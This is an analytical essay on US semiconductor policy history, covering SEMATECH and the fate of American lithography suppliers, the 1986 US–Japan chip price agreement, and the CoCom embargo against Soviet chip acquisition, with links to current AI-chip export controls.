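SEMATECH originally promised to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) judged it on course to meet a narrower technical goal, which was to show by the end of that year that it could make state-of-the-art chips using only American equipment. That would bring the United States level with Japan in equipment, but Japanese companies would still have higher yields and lower costs. The United States had stopped losing market share, though GAO could not say how much of this was due to SEMATECH.

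The turnaround has several other possible explanations. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The 1986 trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition. Demand was also shifting from memory chips, where Japan was strongest, toward microprocessors, where American companies led. Irwin and Klenow thought these changes might account for most of the turnaround.

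The timing supports those who doubt that SEMATECH drove the industry's recovery. American chipmakers' profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work, and new research normally takes a year or more to improve production. In *SEMATECH 1990*, a report for a federal advisory council, Mayer (1990) wrote that chipmakers were recovering while their suppliers remained weak, and the council recommended another $100 million a year. If SEMATECH had driven the recovery, the suppliers it was paying should have been among the first to benefit.

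Individual members reported gains. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year to take part, believed SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and efficiency. This is Intel's own estimate, but it is plausible that SEMATECH helped its members make chips more cheaply without being the reason the industry recovered.

### Complaints and departures

Small chipmakers had the clearest grievance. To join, a company with $20 million in sales would have had to pay 5 percent of its sales, while one with $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Cypress Semiconductor and others said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year in Austin. GAO interviewed executives of ten non-members, most of whom gave cost as their main reason for staying out. The ten companies had generally received slight benefits at most, but half of the executives still thought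 SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) was harsher and called SEMATECH's record a warning rather than a blueprint.

Not all SEMATECH members agreed with its focus on helping suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in January 1992 and Harris a year later, complaining that the consortium had given up developing advanced production processes and was instead handing cash to equipment companies.

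The large members shaped the program around their own needs, as Congress had more or less asked them to do. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1990* (1992) repeats a more troubling finding from an earlier report, that at least two members had included part of their SEMATECH contributions in costs they submitted to the government for reimbursement. If the government paid, public money covered part of the companies' half of the budget as well as the government's own.

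Nobody had decided when SEMATECH's federal subsidy should end. When GAO raised this in 1992, SEMATECH officials suggested that support could continue until one of the largest members found the benefits too small and left, which would have let the recipients decide. Yet in 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the federal money, which is unusual for an industry that has captured a subsidy. By some accounts, SEMATECH and the government had understood from the start that the subsidy would last no more than ten years.

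### GCA and the limits of a better machine

The suppliers most needed help with lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate (a mask) and largely determines how small a chip's features can be. The main tool was the stepper, which prints one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer along and prints the next. American companies' share of world lithography sales fell from 71 percent in 1983 to 29 percent in 1988, as Nikon and Canon of Japan took over the market.

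GCA, a Massachusetts company, was among the world's largest equipment makers in 1979. By 1988 it was deep in debt, and the conglomerate General Signal rescued it. Making GCA's stepper more reliable became SEMATECH's most expensive project. The consortium bought 14 of the machines and placed them in four members' factories, where engineers could see how reliably they ran in production. It also paid GCA to develop a new model.

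The research could produce a better stepper, but GCA also needed customers. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reported that two projects with principal American suppliers were behind schedule and that the companies' future sales were in doubt. By late 1992, General Signal wanted to sell its loss-making chip equipment business, according to Tech Monitor. GCA closed the following year. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts SEMATECH's spending on GCA at $75 million.

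SEMATECH's members were the obvious customers for an American supplier's machines, but the consortium could not make them buy. A chipmaker that had built its production around Nikon's machines would take a risk by switching to a supplier that might not survive. Each company could sensibly refuse that risk while agreeing that the country needed an American supplier.

The other American hope was Perkin-Elmer's lithography division. The Silicon Valley Group (SVG) bought control of it in 1990, with backing from IBM and a development contract from SEMATECH. SVG outlasted GCA, and its fate became tied to the development of lithography using a new kind of light.

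### How American research ended up in Dutch machines

Shorter wavelengths of light can print smaller features on a chip. By the 1980s engineers knew that the deep ultraviolet light in use would eventually reach its limit. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a far shorter wavelength, but air and glass absorb it, so a machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Today's machines make the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second.

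*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) follows the technology from its beginnings. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early results in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed him. AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government that year, and reviewers replied that nobody would ever need features as small as a tenth of a micron. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, took up the idea in 1988. ASML's *Making EUV* credits Bill Brinkman of Bell Laboratories with persuading the Energy Department to pay for research at Livermore and Sandia, another of its laboratories. DARPA started its own program on several kinds of advanced lithography in 1991 and spent about $1 billion on it over 14 years.

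The Energy Department's money for EUV ran out in the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel led a group of companies, called EUV LLC, that committed $250 million and paid the whole cost of the laboratories' EUV research. In return the companies got the rights to the resulting inventions. The investment was risky, as a SEMATECH task force that same year ranked EUV fourth among the likely successors to existing lithography.

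EUV LLC also needed a manufacturer to turn the research into machines. The strongest candidates were Nikon and Canon, but the US government wanted to reduce the dominance of Japanese lithography companies and would not let the group license the technology to them. Intel pushed for ASML, a smaller Dutch company, though some officials objected that taxpayer-funded technology would go abroad. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build a large factory in the United States, buy 55 percent of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers and share the results of its European research.

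In 2001 ASML bought SVG, after a long national security review that required it to give up one SVG subsidiary. The purchase brought ASML closer to Intel, which had long relied on SVG's machines, and left the United States without a lithography company of its own. SEMATECH had backed both GCA and SVG, but within fifteen years of the consortium's founding, GCA had closed and a foreign competitor owned SVG.

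EUV then took much longer and cost much more than expected. Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML ran short of money, so in 2012 its biggest customers agreed to fund further research and buy shares in the company. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML shipped its first production machine in 2013, but products with chips made on EUV machines did not go on sale until 2019, more than thirty years after Kinoshita's talk.

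ASML is now the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has about 90 percent of the lithography market. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15 percent of each EUV machine itself and depends on some 5,000 suppliers. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany and the light source from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought. A rival would have to reproduce much of this network, which is a large part of why a government that blocks sales can expect the block to last for some time.

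Today's chip controls depend on this bottleneck. Making any leading AI chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so the Dutch government's refusal to let ASML sell EUV machines to China limits what Chinese factories can make. Factories can use older deep ultraviolet machines instead, but production is slower and costs more. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines, compared with nine using EUV.

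US officials in the 1990s wanted American companies to make EUV lithography machines, and did not plan the policy as a means of control. They shut out Nikon and Canon, which helped create a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. A former head of EUV LLC later blamed the policy for the lack of competition. The US government can use this bottleneck only with Dutch cooperation, which it would not have needed if an American company had built the machines.

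### The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake

The CHIPS Act of 2022 revived public funding for American chipmaking on a much larger scale. SEMATECH was not allowed to sell chips, and it had no say over where its members built their factories. By 1992 several members were building advanced factories in Europe and Asia, and GAO warned that the consortium's success might not create many American jobs. The CHIPS Act addresses that problem directly by devoting most of its money to factories in the United States.

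The act also provided for a research center, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, and CSIS notes that many observers saw SEMATECH as the precedent for it. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit running the center, saying the previous administration had set up the arrangement unlawfully. A center that relies mainly on public money is more exposed to a change of government than SEMATECH was, because SEMATECH's members had provided half of its funding and could keep it going when federal support ended.

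The same month, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that was CHIPS Act grant money it had awarded Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

Government support for SEMATECH went to a group of competitors for work that most of them could use. Now that the government owns shares in one chipmaker, it gains if that company does well against the others. The Commerce Department also administers export controls on AI chips, so it regulates an industry in which the government is a shareholder. That creates a risk of regulatory capture even if no official acts improperly. GAO asked when public support for SEMATECH should end, and the same question applies to the shareholding, which lasts until the government decides to sell.

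## The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

In the summer of 1986, the United States and Japan agreed that the US Commerce Department would set minimum prices for each Japanese company's memory chips and that Japan's government would encourage its manufacturers to buy more foreign chips. A confidential side letter specified a foreign share of slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. SEMATECH, founded a year later, helped American chipmakers with public money, whereas the trade agreement cost taxpayers very little because chip buyers paid for it through higher prices.

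### The companies that wanted a deal

Memory prices collapsed in 1985, when sales of small computers dipped after several years of rapid growth. A 256-kilobit DRAM cost $31 in early 1984 and $3 by the middle of 1985. American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese rivals reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Of the American companies that sold DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, stayed in the business.

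*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) gives the fullest account of what they and others did next. Irwin is openly critical of the agreement, and in 1986 and 1987 he worked for the President's Council of Economic Advisers, where economists doubted the industry's case. He distinguishes companies that sold chips and wanted high prices from companies such as IBM, which made chips for their own products, bought many more, and wanted low prices. The Semiconductor Industry Association included both. They could agree that Japan's market was closed to them, and in June 1985 the association filed a complaint under Section 301, a law that lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices.

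US chipmakers could not agree about dumping, which means selling abroad at less than a fair price, so individual companies filed those complaints. Micron filed the first, over 64K DRAMs. Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and National Semiconductor followed with one over EPROMs, which are erasable, reprogrammable memory chips that keep their contents without power. The Commerce Department then opened a case on larger DRAMs without a company complaint.

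The evidence that imports had caused the damage was thin. Japan's share of American purchases in the 64K case had fallen from 29 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985, and weak demand accounted for about three-quarters of the revenue that American chip companies lost in 1985. But the complaints gave American negotiators a deadline and a threat. The Commerce Department had calculated preliminary duties of 20 to 109 percent on the larger DRAMs, and Japan had until the end of July 1986 to settle. Association representatives often sat in a room next to the talks so American officials could ask them what was acceptable.

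### How officials calculated a minimum price

Japanese companies reported their costs and American sales to the Commerce Department, which gave each company its own minimum prices every quarter. An efficient producer could therefore charge less than an inefficient one. Flamm explains in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* that the department took this method from American dumping law and calculated a "fair value" from the cost of making the chip.

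The governments also agreed on a formula for other chips, such as microprocessors, that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was to monitor. It appears in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), the text they filed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty of the time:

fair value = (manufacturing cost + general expenses) × 1.08

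General expenses covered selling, interest, administration and research, and companies had to count them as at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost. The 1.08 multiplier added a profit of 8 percent. A chip that cost $2.00 to make therefore had a fair value of at least $2.38.

This kind of calculation works badly for memory chips. Under the formula, companies had to spread the cost of idle production lines over the chips they did make. If a line has fixed costs of $4 million a quarter and makes four million chips, each chip carries $1 of those costs. If weak demand halves output, each carries $2, so the fair value rises while the market price falls. Chipmakers' costs also fall quickly as they gain experience, and *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) argued that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry because it ignored this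 effect.

Problems appeared within weeks. The Commerce Department based its first minimum prices on old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. The department lowered the minimums for the next quarter after the chipmakers' association gave it better data.

### Enforcement in third countries and the 1987 tariffs

A price floor only in the United States would have made American computer makers pay more for memory than their foreign rivals, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips abroad. The association therefore insisted on ending dumping worldwide. Japan promised "appropriate actions" against low-priced exports to the United States, but for exports to other countries, it promised only to monitor costs and prices. MITI had no legal power to make companies cut their output.

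Under the CoCom embargo, Japanese exporters already needed licenses for chips so that officials could keep them from the Soviet bloc. In November 1986 MITI began using the license applications to check prices as well, and in January 1987 it lowered the value at which a shipment needed a license from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint, records that applications almost doubled and that some took several months. Japan maintained that the delays were administrative and that it had never refused a license because of price. Even so, officials had used a security control against the Soviet bloc to slow chip sales to places like Singapore and West Germany. MITI also issued demand forecasts to guide production, and in February 1987 it recommended that companies cut output by 10 percent.

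Chips still sold below the minimum price. Dealers reportedly bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A trunk held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 could save the buyer more than $40,000 a trip. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, one of the two American companies the price floor helped most, was reportedly among the least cooperative with MITI's instructions. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents for the Japanese company Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japan's negotiators.

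The two governments also disagreed about what Japan had promised on market share. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would gain slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market, and considered that "this can be realized". It added that the result would depend partly on competition and on the foreign companies' sales efforts. American officials treated this as a commitment but could not publish the letter to prove it. The foreign share was 8.5 percent just before the agreement and 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986.

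President Reagan retaliated in April 1987 with tariffs of 100 percent on Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, covering about $300 million in trade. His officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to lack of progress on market share. Irwin reports that some people at MITI were secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese companies that they should follow the ministry's directives. Most did, and by November the administration had lifted the tariffs tied to dumping.

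The GATT panel ruled in 1988 that MITI's pressure illegally restricted exports to third countries, even though its requests were not legally binding. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that Japan then decided to collect price information only after chips had left the country. Memory prices had been high for more than a year when Japan made this decision.

### Prices, profits and who paid

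The price of a 256K DRAM rose 59 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although DRAMs normally get much cheaper every year. Singapore told the GATT panel that its electronics companies were paying at least $2.70 for DRAMs that had cost $1.80 before the agreement. The price floor did not apply inside Japan, where long-term supply prices hardly changed, so Japanese computer makers gained an advantage over American ones.

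Most of the extra money went to the companies the United States had accused. Market analysts put Japanese producers' 1988 profits on one-megabit DRAMs, the next generation after 256K, at $1.2 billion. Baldwin calculated that Japanese companies made about 90 percent of the memory that benefited from the price floor. The main American winners were Texas Instruments, which made as much as 60 percent of its 1988 profits from DRAMs, and Micron, which increased its sales sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

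According to Irwin, none of the American companies that had stopped making DRAMs started again. Motorola came closest, but it bought unfinished chips from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia, which avoided the minimum prices. Irwin thinks the others were right to stay out, since microprocessors and similar chips were more profitable and had less volatile prices.

He also cites a rough estimate that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million. By the same estimate, the agreement accounted for about 2,300 American chip jobs, at a cost to buyers of roughly $520,000 each. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* quotes Flamm's estimate that higher chip prices added more than $100 to a $600 personal computer.

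The agreement's share of the price rise is harder to determine. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to the 1988 surge in demand for computers and to MITI's production cuts, which had discouraged companies from building new capacity. From 1989, American DRAM prices were well above the official minimums, so the minimums were no longer keeping prices up. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, pointed to coordination among the producers. He found that before 1986 they seemed to have restricted output or exports successfully only when officials intervened over a trade dispute. Irwin accepts that they may have learned from the agreement how to do so without official help.

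EPROMs had minimum prices too, but their price did not jump. American companies had never stopped making them, and Japanese producers had a much smaller share of the market than they did for DRAMs. This suggests that the floor raised DRAM prices as much as it did because so few companies outside Japan could make up the shortfall in supply.

Irwin and Flamm differ more about what governments should learn from the agreement. Irwin calls the industry's demands "in some ways outrageous" and treats the agreement as ordinary protectionism, in which trade officials could not form their own view of what was good for the economy. *Mismanaged Trade* argues for new international rules on how governments and companies may behave in high-tech industries. Flamm thinks governments managed this trade badly, but he does not conclude that they should leave it alone. The 1986 agreement is better evidence for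 Irwin's doubts than for Flamm's remedy, because nobody had tried that remedy.

### How chip buyers changed the agreement

Computer makers had not opposed the original complaint. Their main trade group, the American Electronics Association, which also represented chipmakers, wrote to the government in support. Many of its members wanted Japan's market opened and saw the threatened dumping duties as a bargaining tool. They complained as soon as the first minimum prices came out, but their association was too large and divided to do much about it.

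In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard formed the Computer Systems Policy Project, which took up the semiconductor agreement first. It copied the chipmakers' method of sending chief executives to Washington with a position they had already agreed on. The US Trade Representative's office, faced with two powerful industries, told them to work out their differences. In October 1990 the two industries jointly proposed dropping the minimum prices and keeping the 20 percent target.

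The five-year agreement that the governments reached in June 1991 followed this proposal closely. It ended the minimum prices, which American buyers had been paying for, and kept the target, which mostly burdened Japanese companies. The target moved from the side letter into the main text, with a statement that it was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The United States removed the last $165 million of tariffs in return.

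This is a fairly pure case of capture, because in both negotiations the American government took whatever position the organized companies had agreed on. The economist Andrew Dick, in a comment published with Irwin's study, thought the chipmakers were less successful than they looked, since they lost the price protection once buyers organized. That is true, but the buyers took about two and a half years to form their own group and nearly five to change the policy.

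Whether Japan met the target also depended on how the foreign share was measured. During the 1991 talks, Japan put the share at 19 percent and the United States put it at 13 percent, according to Tech Monitor, because Japan counted chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary. By the American association's own figures, the foreign share was nearly 20 percent even before the 1986 agreement, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for themselves. On the official American measure, the share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992 but fell to about 18 percent by mid-1993, and the United States asked for emergency talks.

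### US Memories

American computer makers also had two chances to respond to the shortage by paying for an American supplier. In 1988, an entrepreneur tried to start a DRAM company with cash from investors and lease guarantees from chip users. DRAMs had been scarce for about a year, and some computer companies had cut production or raised prices, but no large company would sign. "It was all talk, no action," the entrepreneur said in the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails*.

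The second attempt, US Memories, had much stronger backing. In June 1989 IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and four chipmakers put up $50,000 each to launch it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that it would need $500 million from shareholders and another $500 million in loans. IBM would license its design for a four-megabit DRAM, and the company planned four factories, with the first chips due in 1991. Chip users were to own 70 percent of the company and commit to minimum purchases. Under the terms Irwin describes, a company with 5 percent of the shares would have to buy 2.5 percent of the output.

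No other company joined the seven founders, and large buyers, including Apple and Sun Microsystems, would not commit to future purchases. US Memories lowered its target to $300 million and missed that too, and its president, Sanford Kane, announced its end on January 15, 1990, according to Physics Today. By then, Time's *No Thanks, No Memories* reported, a worldwide glut had lowered memory prices and many potential investors had backed out.

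The glut cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1988 plan had failed during a shortage. An American supplier would have made every computer maker safer, including those that paid nothing toward it, so each company had a reason to let others pay and remain free to buy from the cheapest producer. SEMATECH had the same difficulty getting its members to buy American lithography machines.

### Korean producers and the general mechanism

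The new suppliers came from South Korea. The minimum prices did not apply to Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, which could sell at the higher world price or slightly undercut it. Irwin judges that this accelerated their entry into DRAMs, but does not claim that it caused it. In 1992 Micron filed dumping complaints again, this time against the Korean producers. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates Samsung's rapid rise, and the decline of the Japanese producers, to the slump that followed 1995, several years after the minimum prices had ended.

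When a government restricts a product that comes from a few suppliers, the price rises, and the higher price helps pay for new suppliers outside the restriction. This effect can outlast the restriction. Suppose a new company builds a $150 million factory that makes 50 million chips a year for three years, so the factory costs $1.00 per chip. Because the company is inexperienced, it spends another $2.00 making each chip.

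| | Cost per chip | Price | Profit per chip | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the restriction | $3.00 | $2.20 | –$0.80 | –$120 million |
| With the restriction | $3.00 | $3.50 | $0.50 | $75 million |

The prices in this example, $2.20 and $3.50, are those of the 256K DRAM in 1986 and 1988, and the costs are invented. Nobody would build the factory at $2.20, but at $3.50 the company makes money while it gains experience. If that experience cuts its production cost to $1.10 per chip, it can make chips in a second factory for $2.10 each, including the cost of the factory. It then no longer needs the restriction when the price falls back to $2.20.

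This works only if the restricted suppliers hold enough of the market that buyers cannot easily turn to someone else, as EPROM buyers could. The price must also stay high long enough to pay for a factory, or investors must at least expect it to. US Memories lost its investors when prices fell. Finally, someone outside the restriction must be able and willing to make the product. American chipmakers had the skill but had better uses for their money.

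Finally, the restriction must not cover what the new supplier needs to produce. The 1986 agreement did not stop Korean companies from buying chipmaking equipment. Chinese AI chipmakers gain customers when the United States blocks sales of American chips, but they also face controls on the machines they need to make their own.

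## The allied technology embargo and the Soviet chip industry

The CoCom embargo against the Soviet bloc lasted 45 years and covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Soviet agents and buyers still obtained Western chips, thousands of production machines and a complete memory factory, but the Soviet chip industry remained years behind. Scholars and former officials disagree about how much the embargo contributed to this lag.

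### An agreement without a treaty

The United States and its allies founded CoCom in 1949, and its members came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They never signed a treaty, relying instead on what Lind and Mastanduno describe in *Hard Then, Harder Now* as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". This suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate three lists of controlled items, covering munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods.

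Each government then applied the lists under its own law, which left gaps. Some countries could restrict products but not technical data. According to ChinaTalk, only the United States controlled what foreign buyers did with its goods.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it militarily. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of these requests a year. One American exception let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too. They also resented how slow and inflexible the United States was about what belonged on the lists, as GAO's *Export Controls* reported in 1979.

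### The Bucy Report

In 1976 a Pentagon task force of officials and executives argued that U.S. export controls should focus less on products and more on the know-how to design and manufacture them. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report after the task force's chairman, Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments.

The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductor devices. It ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country by how much the recipient learned from each. Turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, and licenses that included extensive teaching came at the top. Sales of finished products without technical manuals came near the bottom, because the task force thought engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking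 a product apart. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, a machine that completes a production line and lets a factory make full use of the rest.

The controls were meant to protect American lead time. If both countries were improving a technology in small steps, controls could only slow the narrowing of the gap. If American engineers had made a sudden leap, the task force wanted to withhold every important part of it. It put little faith in buyers' promises about how they would use a product. Sellers were supposed to report violations by their own customers but had little reason to.

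In return for tighter control of know-how, the task force wanted to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list and let most product sales through. American officials were receiving more than 200 license requests a day and seemed to give routine sales the same attention as factories. The task force's argument may have been right, but the people making it had a stake in the outcome. The proposal would have made the products of companies like Bucy's easier to export while stopping competitors from selling manufacturing methods. The task force also complained that some companies were selling know-how that others in their industry considered proprietary.

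The Pentagon took up the Bucy Report's argument about know-how and drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, including software and computer networking. Officials could at least try to tell a product's civilian buyers from its military ones, but manufacturing methods serve both, so restricting know-how brought much more civilian technology under control. The Bucy Report had also warned that even commercial computers gave Soviet users a "cultural" preparedness for advanced technology by training programmers and accustoming managers to large systems, an argument that could justify controlling almost any computer.

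After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten controls on personal computers. The Pentagon still insisted on these controls in the 1980s, when shops worldwide sold the machines. Soviet buyers could legally buy computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and CoCom lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990.

The report therefore helped to lengthen a list that it had recommended shortening. Lind and Mastanduno put part of the blame on domestic politics. Members of Congress publicized cases in which Western trade seemed to help the Soviet military, such as the army trucks in Afghanistan that were built at a plant with Western equipment. Officials risked very little by keeping an item on the list, but could be blamed for the next such case if they removed it.

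### What Soviet agents and buyers obtained

Directorate T was the branch of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, that acquired Western technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates it to 1963, while the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* dates it to 1970. By the mid-1980s the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, according to the Department of Defense's public white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which also describes two Soviet programs.

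The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production, ran one program to collect Western technology. Designers in twelve industries asked for Western documents or samples, and the commission compiled their requests into a list with a budget for each item. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year, and the collectors satisfied about a third of the requests each year. In one case, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet buyers got one, and engineers copied the design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work.

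The second program, which the Ministry of Foreign Trade ran with the intelligence services, sought production equipment in bulk. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s it brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. In one year these included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating wafers. Private traders did much of the work, using dummy companies and false export papers. One of them, a West German named Richard Mueller, once had more than 75 firms. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven American VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

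Some of what the Soviet Union acquired required no deception. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents its collectors gathered each year were unclassified. Soviet buyers could also legally import electronics-grade silicon until 1980, and they bought hundreds of tons of it. After the West restricted those sales, they kept buying through intermediaries.

### How officials estimated the damage

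In April 1982 the CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* described this collection as a national program. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, said the same year that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands had come through the Soviet intelligence services. That is a share of the items acquired, not of the Soviet weapons that relied on stolen technology, and it includes material that intelligence officers gathered openly. It is also weak evidence of how well export controls were working, because controls restrict sales and cannot prevent espionage, as the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* points out.

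Much better evidence had already reached the West. In the spring of 1981 a KGB officer named Vetrov began passing documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. According to Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024), he provided some 4,000 pages and identified 250 officers of Line X, Directorate T's operating arm. The material, which France shared with the United States, included Soviet ministries' own reports on what they had received and how much money it had saved them.

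The Department of Defense drew on these papers when it estimated in 1985 that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed most of this change to diverted equipment but did not explain how it had measured the lead.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret study from six months earlier, measured the gap by counting the years between an American company's first delivery of a product and a Soviet factory's first delivery of an equivalent. By this measure, Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind and memory chips three to five. But the measure doesn't account for how many chips a factory makes or how reliable they are. The CIA noted that including volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead, which it expected to grow through the rest of the decade. A public white paper gave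 a similar number without either qualification and described the gap as closing.

The Soviet and American officials who handled these figures had reasons to prefer large ones. Soviet managers made themselves look more important by reporting big savings from Western technology. The Department of Defense acknowledged this but still judged the reported savings conservative. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies study of export controls, gave the same warning about the Farewell papers. On the American side, alarming estimates helped the Pentagon argue for stricter controls and the intelligence agencies argue for stronger counterintelligence.

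The panel behind the 1987 study saw highly classified intelligence and had no control program to defend. It concluded that the Soviet Union was roughly five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be catching up. The National Academies reported in a later study that, by the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' own estimates, Soviet acquisitions had not reduced the West's lead. Microelectronics could have been an exception, but these findings make it hard to accept that theft and smuggling had cut the lead in half.

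### Why copying did not close the gap

A country that relies on copying will be behind by at least the time that copying takes:

lag = time to obtain the original + time to copy it + time to start production

If these steps take one year, three years and one year, the copy appears five years after the original. Better spies could cut the first step to six months, but the lag would still be four and a half years. Stealing more designs would not close the gap either, because the leading companies keep improving their chips while the engineers work on each copy.

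Soviet microprocessors followed this pattern. The CIA estimated that a team needed one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor. The nine Soviet devices it compared with their American models came out three to seven years later. The copy of Intel's 8080A took about five years, by which time Intel was already selling the 8085. The Soviet version of the 8085 took seven. The Department of Defense expected copying to become harder because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on newer chips, understand how they fitted together and master complex processing steps. As a result, the overall gap might widen again.

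Imported factories did not solve the problem either. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a turnkey plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, an early type that stored data in magnetically coated wires. The company itself stopped making this kind of memory that year. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's study attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. This result counts against the Bucy Report, which had ranked turnkey factories as the most effective way to transfer technology and assumed that Soviet industry could supply what they needed.

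Low output also made it harder for Soviet factories to find the faults in their production process. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their success in raising yields to their huge volumes, which quickly revealed the steps that were spoiling chips.

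Soviet managers also had little reason to try new methods. Central planners judged them on whether they met production quotas. Installing an unfamiliar process would interrupt output and could cause a manager to miss the quota, while success brought little reward. Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, wrote in 1982 that Soviet enterprises had nothing like the high risks and high rewards that lead Western companies to adopt new technology. Secrecy also led institutes to repeat work that others had already done, and Soviet organizations bid against one another for Western machines. ChinaTalk gives the example of an IBM computer that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all wanted.

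These problems did less harm to weapons than to industry. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, which needed only small numbers. Designers could also work around unreliable parts. They put three computers on each long-range missile to do the same job, and American analysts knew of no test flight that had failed because of the computers. Designers also used Western documents, and Soviet officials estimated that papers on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a radar. The poor quality of Soviet civilian computers is therefore not enough to show that the embargo achieved its aim of restraining the Soviet military.

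### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the end of CoCom

In late 1983 and early 1984, the Soviet Union acquired several advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and wrote software that let the machines cut complex shapes. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, but ChinaTalk reports that Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and that Norway's recorded the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant.

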